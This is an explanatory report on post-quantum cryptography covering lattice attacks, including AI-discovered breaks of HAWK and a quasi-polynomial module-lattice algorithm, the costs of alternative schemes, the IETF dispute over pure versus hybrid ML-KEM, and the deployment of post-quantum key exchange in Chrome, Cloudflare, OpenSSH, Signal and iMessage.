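Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, made much more progress on a variant in which each state carries more information. Their method needs more of these states than anyone knows how to produce from an LWE problem. It also requires q to be a power of two, but ML-KEM uses q = 3,329, which is prime.

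### Soliloquy, Chen and Simon

The first serious surprise about quantum attacks on lattices came in 2014, when three GCHQ researchers published a lattice scheme they had designed, Soliloquy, along with a quantum attack they had found on it. The public key was an ideal lattice, and the private key was a short element that generates the whole lattice. A quantum algorithm related to Shor's can find a generator, though usually a very long one. All the generators of such a lattice are related by a well-understood pattern, which in cyclotomic rings is regular enough for an ordinary computer to get from the long generator to the short one.

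By 2017 other researchers had extended the idea to every ideal lattice over these rings. Their quantum algorithm quickly finds an arrow within a factor of about 2^√n of the shortest. For n = 256, ignoring smaller terms, the arrow could be up to 65,536 times as long as the shortest, which is useless against ML-KEM. The algorithm also works only for rank 1, and ML-KEM starts at rank 2. Many cryptographers saw the gap between ranks 1 and 2 as a natural barrier.

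On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, posted a much more alarming paper. It claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for plain LWE, with no special structure. The algorithm would have worked only when the errors were much smaller relative to q than they are in ML-KEM, so it would not have broken the standard immediately, but few people would have wanted to rely on ML-KEM for long. Specialists spent the following week on the proof, which few of them could check alone. A reader's comment on Aaronson's *That IACR preprint* mentions a reported bug that Chen said was harmless. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in the ninth and last step. Chen acknowledged that he couldn't repair it.

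*Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* (Zhang, 2025) proposed a replacement for the last two steps of Chen's algorithm. Specialists evidently don't think this rescued the algorithm, since they still treated unstructured LWE as unbroken in November 2026. In the summer of 2026, a researcher at Amazon Web Services claimed another result, in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026), that would have broken LWE through Regev's 2002 route. By 15 August, *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) had reported critical errors in that paper too.

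A wrong proof leaves the problem as open as it was, so the two failures are not evidence that lattices are safe. Others have also continued to use techniques that Chen's paper introduced. The episodes do show that experts thought a fast quantum algorithm for LWE plausible enough to stop their other work and check.

### The attack on HAWK

An attack that needs no quantum computer broke HAWK, the lattice signature scheme that NIST had kept in its additional contest until July 2026. HAWK's private key is a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the HAWK lattice could work in about half as many dimensions. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said their result did not affect HAWK at the time because nobody knew such a symmetry.

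Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found one. It uses the map that sends a root of unity (a number with some power equal to 1) to its negative. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the whole effort, including verification, took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The model ran as a team of agents, one of which dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

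| Version of HAWK | Estimated attack cost before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a practice target) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | At most 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | At most 2¹⁸² |

The attack on the practice target runs in a few hours. The two real versions still cannot be broken in practice, but HAWK-512's security level is now well below the 2¹⁴³ that NIST requires for its lowest category. Doubling the key size would restore the margin, but Green observed that efficiency was HAWK's whole selling point. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, a decision that *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) describes as voluntary.

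ML-DSA was unaffected because its security doesn't depend on hiding a transformation between lattices. A forger has to solve Module-LWE or find a short solution to a set of random equations, and a symmetry of HAWK's lattice doesn't help with either. Green gave the same reason for thinking that the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, which is more closely related to HAWK. He was more troubled that two years of expert review had missed an attack that someone could assemble from published tools, because other lattice schemes may have similar weaknesses.

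### The quasi-polynomial algorithm of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an internal research version of Claude found. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption*, counts 132 main theorems checked in Lean. One paper proves that a quantum computer can solve certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. This removes the supposed barrier between ranks 1 and 2, at least for very large lattices.

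For module lattices of fixed rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings of degree n, the new algorithm takes about n^(c log n) steps, or 2^(c(log₂ n)²), where c depends on the rank. This quasi-polynomial cost grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential one. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had received the results two weeks earlier and used AI models to optimise the attack. It estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking ML-KEM-512 or the smallest version of ML-DSA. Both schemes use n = 256, so (log₂ n)² is 64, and c would have to be at least about 16 for the cost to exceed 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

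The table uses 16, which favors the attacker, and assumes that the computation needed for ordinary sieving grows in proportion to n. Both assumptions are rough.

| Degree n | Sieving | New quantum algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (ML-KEM) | 2¹¹⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁴⁷² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁸⁸⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2³⁷⁷⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2³⁰²⁰⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

The new algorithm beats the older attack only when n is in the thousands, where both would require an infeasible amount of computation. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic". ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by raising the rank, which also makes the new attack harder. FN-DSA, the future standard based on Falcon, raises n from 512 to 1,024 for its stronger version. The new algorithm becomes more competitive as n grows, but 1,024 is still much too small for it to matter.

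How reassuring 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is depends on how the algorithm might improve. Scott Aaronson pointed out in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that constants "can be and very often are improved", and CIRG also expects improvements soon. Improvements of the usual size would make little difference. The number of physical qubits needed for RSA-2048 fell nearly 900-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is only about 10 bits, and this attack would have to improve by around 900 bits. But c is in the exponent, so reducing it from 16 to below 1.8 would make the attack take fewer steps than sieving. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, and a single paper was enough to break SIKE.

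The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on them, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for schemes such as FrodoKEM. How strong the evidence is depends on how hard the models searched, which is presumably why CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems held up, and how much effort they spent on each.

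Specialists disagree more about what to do than about the mathematics. Aaronson thinks it is no longer safe to call structured LWE quantum-resistant in theory, and expects the field to fall back on generic lattices. In 2022 he asked why designers would "dance on the ledge" to save some bandwidth, and he never got an answer that satisfied him. Ryan advises anyone already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change of algorithm is more likely to cause a leak than the new attack is. CIRG recommends continuing the migration with the highest security level each application can support, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also told organisations to carry on, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

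CIRG and Ryan are right about the next few years. A quantum computer that companies already plan to build would break RSA and ECC but not ML-KEM. Aaronson's question is harder to dismiss for data that must stay secret until the 2070s, because someone would have half a century to reduce c.

### What the alternatives cost

The easiest precaution is to use a larger version of the same standard. Moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 adds about 1,600 bytes to a key exchange and doubles the module rank from 2 to 4. The larger version would still be broken by an efficient attack on module lattices in general. Protecting against such an attack requires a different kind of scheme, and the table compares the smallest version of each alternative with the two sizes of ML-KEM.

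| Scheme | What it relies on | Public key and ciphertext, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | Module lattice, rank 2 | 1,568 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Module lattice, rank 4 | 3,136 |
| HQC | Error-correcting code with a repeating pattern | 6,730 |
| FrodoKEM | Unstructured lattice | 19,336 |
| Classic McEliece | Error-correcting code without a repeating pattern | 261,248 |

FrodoKEM would have remained secure even if the November attack had been practical, but a working version of Chen's algorithm with enough tolerance for errors would have broken it. HQC, NIST's chosen backup, avoids lattices but saves space with a repeating pattern much like ML-KEM's. Classic McEliece uses neither lattices nor such a pattern, but each new public key takes up a quarter of a megabyte.

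FrodoKEM would lengthen a browser's opening message from one or two packets to about seven, and some old network equipment would probably mishandle it. A website with a million new connections a day would handle only about 18 extra gigabytes, less than many households use in a week of watching films. Germany's federal cybersecurity office has long recommended FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece for cautious users, but FrodoKEM is not a NIST standard, so most US agencies can't simply switch to it.

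There is less choice for signatures, because SLH-DSA is the only signature scheme NIST has standardised or selected that avoids structured lattices. If it replaced ML-DSA throughout a typical web connection, the signatures and keys would grow from 14,724 bytes to 39,344. Few websites need to accept that increase now, since breaking signatures later wouldn't expose past traffic. SLH-DSA makes more sense for a key that can't be changed in a device meant to last 20 years, where it adds about 5 kilobytes to each software update.

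## Should the new algorithms be used alone or combined with the old?

An organisation that adopts ML-KEM can keep using elliptic curves alongside it, running both key exchanges in each connection so that an attacker must break both to read the traffic. Most browsers already do this. The German and French cybersecurity agencies want everyone to do the same for now. The NSA accepts ML-KEM alone, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards the combination as a stopgap.

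### Two exchanges, one key

The usual hybrid on the web is X25519MLKEM768, which joins the middle size of ML-KEM to X25519, an elliptic-curve exchange that Bernstein designed. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, give the steps for TLS:

1. The browser creates a new ML-KEM key pair and a new X25519 private number. It sends the ML-KEM public key (1,184 bytes) and the X25519 public value (32 bytes).
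2. The server uses the ML-KEM key to encrypt a random value, and returns the ciphertext (1,088 bytes) with an X25519 value of its own (32 bytes).
3. Each side now has two 32-byte secrets, one from each exchange, and joins them end to end.
4. TLS hashes the resulting 64 bytes, together with a record of the messages sent so far, to derive the AES keys.

An attacker who has broken only ML-KEM or only X25519 knows half of the 64 bytes but must still find the other half to derive the keys.

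This protection depends on how the designer combines the two secrets. A careless designer might take half of a 128-bit AES key from each exchange, and anyone who broke one exchange would then have only 2⁶⁴ keys to try. The secrets also need fixed lengths, so that nobody can divide the joined string in two different ways. If the keys did not also depend on the record of messages, an attacker who had broken ML-KEM might swap its ciphertext for a different one that gives the same secret, and neither side would notice. In TLS the keys do depend on that record, so the swap changes them and the connection fails. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn designers not to assume that the same method is secure in other protocols.

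The hybrid exchange uses 2,336 bytes, less than 3% more than the 2,272 bytes for ML-KEM-768 alone. X25519 also adds roughly a tenth of a millisecond of computation on each computer. That is often longer than the ML-KEM half takes, but a server would need about 10,000 new connections a second before X25519 kept one processor core busy.

### Why the German and French agencies want both

The French agency ANSSI advised in papers from 2022 and 2023 against relying on the new algorithms alone until at least 2030, except for hash-based signatures. Its reasons are that cryptanalysts have studied the new algorithms for less time than the old ones and programmers have less experience implementing them safely. Germany's BSI takes much the same view in its technical guidelines.

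The BSI's guideline for TLS recommends purely classical key exchange only until the end of 2031, according to Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026). The BSI has promised to recommend two hybrids built on the NIST curves P-256 and P-384 once their specification is final, which it now is. The guideline does not list X25519MLKEM768, the web's default, so a regulated German company may have to configure a different key exchange.

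SIKE is the best argument for combining the new algorithms with the old. One trial had used it alongside an older algorithm, so when researchers broke SIKE, the trial's users still had the protection they had before.

Mistakes in code are a more ordinary danger. To decrypt each bit, a Kyber program checks whether a number is nearer to 0 or to half of q, and the designers' reference code did this by dividing by q. On some processors, some divisions take longer than others, so the time taken leaked information about the private key. Researchers found the flaw, called KyberSlash, in late 2023. A team that included Bernstein later used it to recover keys from a Raspberry Pi 2 and a common embedded processor, in minutes for one version of the flaw and a few hours for another. Programmers fixed it by replacing the division with a multiplication.

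KyberSlash was a threat to devices that keep one key for a long time, because the attack needs many decryptions with the same key. A hybrid would have kept those devices' messages secret. The flaw would not have exposed much web traffic, since browsers normally create a new ML-KEM key for every connection. It had survived for years in the most closely examined copy of the code, which supports the agencies' point about immature software.

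### Why the NSA and NCSC would rather simplify

In its published questions and answers on CNSA 2.0, the NSA says it has enough confidence in ML-KEM not to require hybrids for security, though it accepts that some products may need them to work with other products. It objects that hybrids make protocols more complicated, and that organisations will later have to migrate again to remove the old algorithm. The NCSC argues similarly, in its guidance on preparing for post-quantum cryptography, that once a CRQC exists, a hybrid will be no more secure than its post-quantum half but will still cost more to run and maintain. It accepts hybrids as an interim measure, provided that the system can move easily to post-quantum algorithms alone.

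The objection about complexity is fair for equipment that someone must test and certify in every configuration, but weaker for browsers. Kernel-Error cites Cloudflare's finding that only about 15% of the servers Cloudflare connects to on customers' behalf use the hybrid. Browsers will need X25519 for years to connect to the rest, so dropping the hybrid wouldn't let anyone delete the old code. Offering ML-KEM alone as well as the hybrids also means more combinations to test, at least until the hybrids disappear.

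In the mailing-list thread *WG Last Call* (Salowey, 2025), John Mattsson of Ericsson gave a more specific reason for wanting a pure option. Some older network equipment drops a connection if the opening message doesn't fit into one packet, and he expected some of that equipment to remain in use into the early 2030s. An ML-KEM-512 key takes 800 bytes and fits, but an X25519MLKEM768 key takes 1,216 bytes and often doesn't. This is an argument for a smaller key, which a hybrid could also provide. Mattsson pointed out that a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-512 would take only 832 bytes, but nobody had standardised one, and he thought it would take years to reach widely used software.

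Government certification used to be another argument for ML-KEM alone, because buyers feared that a hybrid could not pass. NIST settled this in October 2026, when its final transition plan confirmed that hybrid key exchange can be certified under FIPS 140, as Ivezic reports. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the main condition is that the first of the two joined secrets must come from an approved and certified method. X25519MLKEM768 therefore puts the ML-KEM secret first, despite its name, while the hybrids with P-256 and P-384 put the elliptic-curve secret first. An agency with a certified P-256 module can add ML-KEM before its ML-KEM code is certified. Because the testing laboratories have a queue, this makes hybrids the quicker choice for some agencies. The advantage will presumably end when NIST disallows P-256 after 2035.

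None of this changes the NSA's rules for national security systems. A company that sells the same equipment to the Pentagon and to a German ministry may have to support both approaches.

### What if the old half fails?

If X25519 fails, the hybrid still has the full strength of ML-KEM. The question is how much X25519 would have added in the meantime.

| Event | X25519 alone | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid |
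|---|---|---|---|
| A CRQC arrives, ML-KEM holds | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
| Ordinary computers break ML-KEM | Safe until a CRQC | Exposed | Safe until a CRQC |
| Faulty code leaks ML-KEM keys | Safe until a CRQC | Exposed | Safe until a CRQC |
| A quantum computer breaks ML-KEM | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The random-number generator is predictable | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will break ML-KEM with ordinary computers within ten years. Data sent today under ML-KEM alone would then have the same chance of exposure. To read data sent under the hybrid, an attacker would also need a CRQC. Mosca and Piani's experts put the chance of one within ten years at 28–49%. If the two events are independent, the hybrid reduces the chance of exposure to between 1.4% and 2.5%.

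The benefit shrinks for data that must stay secret longer. Shaw's curves, fitted to the same survey, put the chance of a CRQC within 25 years at 85–92%. The hybrid would then prevent only 8–15% of the exposures, though it would delay others. The NCSC is therefore right that the old half loses value over time, but it is still worth adding 64 bytes per connection to keep it. The disclosures of December 2026 about cryptography already in use suggest that the old half could lose value sooner. That would strengthen the case for adding ML-KEM quickly, but not for removing X25519.

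The algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 belongs in the fourth row of the table. If it became practical, an attacker able to run it would have a large quantum computer and could break X25519 as well. CIRG responded to it by encouraging hybrids whose components have different mathematical foundations. X25519 and ML-KEM meet this description, but only ML-KEM is designed to resist a quantum computer. Someone worried about quantum attacks on lattices would have to add a scheme such as HQC. Adding the smallest version of HQC would increase the exchange from 2,336 bytes to 9,066, and the browser's opening message would need about three packets. That might be reasonable for diplomatic cables once NIST has finished the HQC standard.

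The two halves usually share a random-number generator (see the last row of the table). In ML-KEM, the browser recovers the exact random value that the server encrypted. An attacker can pose as an ordinary visitor and collect these values, which are the kind of output needed to exploit the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG. If the values reveal the state of a bad generator, the attacker can also work out the server's X25519 private numbers. Kyber originally hashed the random value before using it, but NIST removed that step because its standard already requires an approved generator.

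### The dispute at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the specifications for TLS. It has no formal members, and its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which their chairs judge from discussion on a public mailing list. The TLS group agreed on hybrids fairly easily. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which supervises the working groups, recorded that the main controversy was about which hybrids to recommend.

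A separate draft by the cryptographer Deirdre Connolly, which let browsers and servers use ML-KEM alone, was far more controversial. The chairs asked the group on 1 April 2025 whether to adopt it, and declared consensus two weeks later. Connolly, who is also a chair, stood aside. Bernstein complained the same day. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), he argued that the chairs had got both the procedure and the conclusion wrong. On cr.yp.to (2025), he compared the plan to standardising cars with seatbelts and then also offering cars without them.

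The IESG denied his appeal because he had not filed it in the required form. In November the IESG asked the responsible area director to review the original decision anyway, and the director told the IETF list that the chairs had been right.

After agreeing to work on the draft, the group still had to approve its text. In December 2025 Salowey, one of the chairs, announced that there was no consensus to publish it as it stood. The largest share of participants wanted to publish it unchanged, but many others wanted changes, and a small, vocal group wanted no such document. Participants argued mostly over what the text should say about reasons to prefer a hybrid.

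A second attempt in February 2026 also failed, and a third opened on 24 June. On his campaign page at cr.yp.to (2026), Bernstein accused the NSA of filling the discussion with its supporters, citing a favourable message from an employee who had never posted to the list before. He also urged readers to join the list and object. A participant in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, thought both sides had tried to stack the vote.

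The chairs declared rough consensus on 19 July. Ivezic's *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) reports that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's post-quantum team, asked for the figures and the method. Salowey replied that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis". Opponents included the cryptographers Tanja Lange and Nadim Kobeissi. The chairs had cited Kobeissi's formal model of TLS, which supports the claim that a hybrid stays secure when one half fails.

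By October the draft, now Connolly's *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (2026), was awaiting final editing before publication. It will be an informational document, not a standard. The official registry of TLS options marks X25519MLKEM768 as recommended, but not the three versions of pure ML-KEM. The lack of a recommendation means only that the IETF has made no statement about whether they are suitable.

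Huitema (2026), an internet engineer, disputed that the IETF was abandoning hybrids, since it had already chosen them. Dukhovni (2026) added that anyone who decides to use ML-KEM alone needs a stable description of how to do it. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, had asked for publication because it was adding its own post-quantum security. These are good reasons to publish, particularly as software already supported the pure versions. But Lange feared that readers would take any IETF document as an endorsement, and buyers who never look at the registry probably will. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible answer but should have explained its count. That seems right, especially since suspicion of private influence on standards largely drove the dispute.

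The immediate effect on web users is likely to be small. Salz wrote in *NSA up to their old tricks* (October 2025) that pure ML-KEM had seen "zero uptake", while the hybrid was already in wide use.

### Why signatures are harder to combine

Combining old and new algorithms is harder in certificates than in key exchange. The two computers in a key exchange can choose a method when they connect, but a certificate carries a signature that an authority made weeks or months earlier, and every browser that visits the site must be able to check it. Size is not the problem, because adding a P-256 signature to an ML-DSA signature takes only 64 more bytes.

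The device checking an update must also require both signatures. Suppose a manufacturer signs its updates with ML-DSA and P-256, and an attacker finds a way to forge ML-DSA signatures. If a device accepts either signature on its own, the attacker can send a forged ML-DSA signature and leave out the other. That device is less secure than one that accepts only P-256, because an attacker can get past it by breaking either algorithm. But a device that requires both signatures will reject updates from any supplier that has not yet upgraded.

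Engineers have designed composite signatures, which combine an old and a new algorithm into one and fail verification if either signature is invalid. Every browser, certificate authority and hardware module would need to support the same pairs of algorithms, and drafts of the format list more than a dozen. Salz said prolonged argument had delayed the format so long that the industry might have stopped waiting for it. In July 2026 the IESG approved a specification for using ML-DSA alone in TLS (*Document Action*, 2026).

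A hybrid signature is also useful for a shorter period. Before a CRQC exists, the old signature would be enough on its own, and afterwards it adds nothing. The combination mainly helps organisations that must switch early and don't want to depend entirely on ML-DSA in the meantime. Removing the old algorithm later could mean replacing root certificates a second time, so the NCSC prefers a single move to post-quantum certificates.

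OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting and signing email, allows lattice schemes only in hybrids. Hybrids are easier to adopt in OpenPGP because users can create their own keys without waiting for a certificate authority. Signers who can tolerate the size of SLH-DSA signatures may not need a hybrid, since both ANSSI and the BSI accept hash-based signatures on their own.

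## How did post-quantum encryption reach browsers and messaging apps?

In July 2016, five months before NIST opened its contest, some Chrome users were running a post-quantum key exchange that Google had added as an experiment. Google announced its removal that November. Over the next eight years, Google, Cloudflare and a few others ran similar trials with different algorithms, and in 2024 Chrome turned one on for all desktop users. Each trial combined the new algorithm with X25519, so the open questions were mostly about speed and compatibility.

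### Google's first trial

In *Experimenting with Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Braithwaite (2016) announced that a small share of connections between desktop Chrome and Google's servers would use CECPQ1, short for "combined elliptic-curve and post-quantum". The post-quantum half was NewHope, the lattice scheme that NIST later dropped. Google wanted cryptanalysts to study lattices more closely, and it wanted to measure how much CECPQ1's larger messages would slow connections. It promised to end the trial within two years so that NewHope would not become a standard by accident.

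Braithwaite's colleague Adam Langley reported on his blog, ImperialViolet, that CECPQ1 added 1 millisecond of delay to the median connection, 20 to the slowest 5% and 150 to the slowest 1% (*CECPQ1 results*, 2016). Nobody reported a failed connection.

That was partly luck, because the trial used TLS 1.2, in which the server picks a method before either side sends a public key. Only servers that had chosen CECPQ1 received the large messages. TLS 1.3, which browsers were about to adopt, saves a round trip by having the browser guess the method and send a key in its opening message. The large key then reaches every server, including those that can't use it, and any equipment that inspects the traffic on the way.

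### Random noise, then real keys

In February 2018 Langley tested the effect by adding random bytes to the opening messages of Chrome's test versions. He had first tried 10,000 extra bytes, roughly the size of an unstructured-lattice key, on 2,500 popular websites, and 21 of them failed, including LinkedIn. ImperialViolet's *Post-quantum confidentiality for TLS* (2018) estimates that a key that size would lengthen the median desktop handshake by 71%, compared with 6% for the 1,100 bytes of a structured-lattice key. Langley concluded that the web should probably use structured lattices. That choice has looked less safe since Anthropic's results of November 2026.

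When browsers and the Google and Cloudflare servers each sent 1,100 bytes of noise, the median connection slowed by 5.5 milliseconds on desktops and 9.6 on phones. The slowest 5% of connections slowed by 137 milliseconds on desktops and 159 on phones. These delays were much longer than in 2016. Langley pointed out that TLS 1.2 had skipped the key exchange for returning visitors, who made up about half of all connections, and that people who run test versions of Chrome tend to have worse networks.

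The next trial, in 2019, compared two real algorithms. CECPQ2 used HRSS, a version of NTRU with keys of about 1,100 bytes. CECPQ2b used the smallest version of SIKE, which had keys of about 330 bytes but needed far more computation. Google assigned 30% of the test browsers to each and another 30% to a control group, and Cloudflare ran the servers. Kwiatkowski and Valenta report more than 10 million handshakes over the first 40 days in *The TLS Post-Quantum Experiment*. HRSS was faster for most connections, and SIKE was faster only among the slowest. On the slowest 1% of Android connections, handshakes took over 4 seconds with HRSS and about 3.5 with SIKE.

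For another 13 days, each browser switched between the methods at random. HRSS was at least as fast as SIKE for 80% of the 3,900 clients with enough data, and the gap was under 70 milliseconds for 99% of them. HRSS did better despite two biases towards SIKE listed in ImperialViolet's *Real-world measurements of structured-lattices and supersingular isogenies in TLS* (2019): the trial left out weaker processors, and its users had poorer networks than most people.

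When researchers broke SIKE three years later, X25519 still protected any recorded connections from the trial, so users who had tested SIKE were no worse off than the control group.

HRSS had a different problem. It often made the browser's opening message too long for one network packet. Some equipment couldn't handle this, so a small but significant share of connections broke. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) estimates that without this problem, Chrome would have begun its rollout about five years earlier.

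Langley had expected this kind of trouble. In ImperialViolet's *CECPQ2* (2018), he argued against waiting for NIST because TLS 1.3 had already taken more than two years to deploy, largely due to bugs in other companies' products. Because work started early, much of the delay over post-quantum keys happened before a standard existed.

### Switched on by default

OpenSSH adopted post-quantum encryption by default before any browser did. SSH was an easier place to start, because the two computers compare lists of methods before they send any keys. In April 2022, OpenSSH's developers made a hybrid of NTRU Prime and X25519 the default. They acted "ahead of cryptographically-relevant quantum computers" because traffic could be recorded and decrypted later (OpenSSH, 2022). NIST rejected NTRU Prime three months later, but this did little harm because the developers could add a hybrid with ML-KEM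 alongside it. They made the ML-KEM hybrid the default in April 2025. OpenSSH now warns users whose connection has no post-quantum protection.

Google tried a hybrid of X25519 and Kyber on 10% of ordinary Chrome users for several months before releasing it more widely. Adrian (2024), in *Intent to Ship*, reported that the hybrid lengthened handshakes by 4–6% and that three companies had already fixed incompatible products. A colleague argued in the same thread that only a full release would reveal any remaining faults.

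Chrome 124 turned on hybrid post-quantum key exchange for all desktop users in April 2024, and office workers soon found that they could not reach websites. BornCity's *Chrome 124 breaks TLS handshake* lists Fortinet, SonicWall and Palo Alto Networks among the makers of affected equipment. *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility* (Ahmad, 2025) describes servers that read from the network only once, received only the first of two packets and rejected it as malformed. Firewalls from Versa Networks failed when the two packets arrived in the wrong order. The company did not release a fix until March 2025, and its customers had to switch the feature off until then.

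In Chrome 131, Google replaced the draft version of Kyber with the final ML-KEM, although the two were incompatible (Google, *A new path for Kyber on the web*, 2024). Android users had to wait until Chrome 133 because the extra packet had measurably slowed page loading on phones. Google (2025) put the added delay at 50–100% on very slow connections.

None of these companies yet faced an official deadline. Google could go first because it controls both Chrome and some of the world's busiest servers, so it could change both ends of a connection, measure the result and reverse the change if necessary. Cloudflare, which serves nearly 20% of all websites (Westerbaan, 2026, *The road ahead to a fully post-quantum Internet*), turned on post-quantum key exchange for almost all its customers in 2022 without requiring them to do anything. The hybrid limited the damage if the new algorithm failed, and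 older browsers continued to use X25519. The main drawbacks were a few milliseconds of delay per connection and the need to repair other companies' firewalls.

Upgrading its own internal connections took Cloudflare more work than any of its other post-quantum projects. In 2023 it asked every engineering team to stop and check what cryptography their products used. Most upgrades were simple, and many teams found that a routine software update had already added post-quantum encryption, but upgrades to some connections were still unfinished in October 2025.

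### What 70% of browser traffic means

| Date | Visitors' traffic to Cloudflare with post-quantum key exchange | Customers' own servers that support it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | – | 0.5% |
| March 2024 | Nearly 2% | – |
| October 2025 | Over 50% | 3.7% |
| April 2026 | Over 65% | – |
| September 2026 | About 70% | About 15% |
| December 2026 | 70–73% | – |

The March 2024 figure, from *The state of the post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2024), covers all TLS 1.3 connections, while the later figures cover only people's browsing. This difference exaggerates the growth somewhat, but most of the growth is real. All the major browsers adopted the hybrid in this period, and Apple began turning it on in its operating systems in autumn 2025. Martin reported the figure of about 70% on 1 December 2026.

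GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that the two columns measure different things. Suppose a modern browser sends nine requests to one site and an old program sends one request to another. Then 90% of the requests have post-quantum protection. If only one of the two sites' servers supports the hybrid, the second column would show 50%, no matter which one. The gap between 70% and 15% therefore isn't the share of visits that lose protection halfway.

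When Cloudflare has no stored copy of a page, it fetches one from the customer's server (the "origin") over a second connection, which may be protected only by the old key exchange. Cloudflare's scans found that sending every origin a post-quantum key would break 0.05% of connections, so at first it checked with each origin before sending one, which added a round trip. More recently, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS45*, it has been testing origins in advance and starting with the strongest method each one supports.

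The 70% figure also leaves out automated traffic and everything that doesn't pass through Cloudflare, and it covers only key exchange, not signatures. Links between company offices were well behind browsers in April 2026, when Cloudflare released post-quantum encryption for them.

### Conversations that last for years

A browser makes new keys for each connection and soon discards them. But a chat can last for years, on phones that are often offline, and an attacker might copy the keys from one of the phones during that time. A messaging app therefore has to protect the start of the conversation and keep renewing its keys.

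Signal dealt with the start in September 2023. Its new opening exchange, PQXDH, works like this when Alice first writes to Bob:

1. Bob's phone has already uploaded several public keys to Signal's server. They include his long-term elliptic-curve identity key, some shorter-lived elliptic-curve keys, and Kyber-1024 keys that carry a signature from his identity key.
2. Alice's phone downloads a set of these keys and checks the signatures.
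3. It creates a new elliptic-curve key and performs three or four exchanges between Alice's keys and Bob's. It also uses Bob's Kyber key to encrypt a random secret.
4. It hashes all the results together to get the conversation's first key.
5. It sends Bob the first message, along with the Kyber ciphertext and Alice's public keys. Bob's phone repeats the calculation the next time it is online.

After that, Signal's "ratchet" keeps changing the keys. For each message, the phone hashes its current key to get the next one and deletes the old one, so a thief who steals the current key can't read earlier messages. Each time one person replies to the other, the phones also run a new elliptic-curve exchange and mix in the result, so a thief who copied the keys once soon can't read new messages either. The public value for this exchange takes only 32 bytes, so every message can carry it.

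PQXDH left the ratchet unchanged. Someone who had only recorded the traffic would still need to break Kyber, because every later key depends partly on the first one. But someone who had copied the keys from a phone in 2024 and later obtained a CRQC could break each new elliptic-curve exchange and read everything sent after the theft. Replacing the ratchet's 32-byte elliptic-curve keys with ML-KEM would fix this but add over a kilobyte to nearly every message.

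Apple's PQ3 protocol, introduced for iMessage in March 2024, renews post-quantum keys less often than elliptic-curve keys. Each conversation starts with a key exchange that combines Kyber-1024, a post-quantum algorithm, with the elliptic curve P-256. The phones then renew the elliptic-curve part with every reply, but run a new Kyber-768 exchange only about once every 50 messages, and at least once a week. That exchange takes 2,272 bytes, an average of about 45 bytes per message. Someone who stole a phone's current keys and had a quantum computer able to break elliptic-curve encryption could read messages only until the next Kyber exchange.

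Signal added its own post-quantum ratchet in October 2025. It divides an ML-KEM-768 key into small pieces and attaches them to ordinary messages. A message carrying the whole key would be easy to recognise, and an attacker who controlled the network could block it to prevent the keys from being renewed. If each message carried 32 bytes, the 1,184-byte key would need 37 messages. Signal encodes the key so that the recipient can rebuild it from any large enough set of pieces, so losing or blocking a few only delays the exchange.

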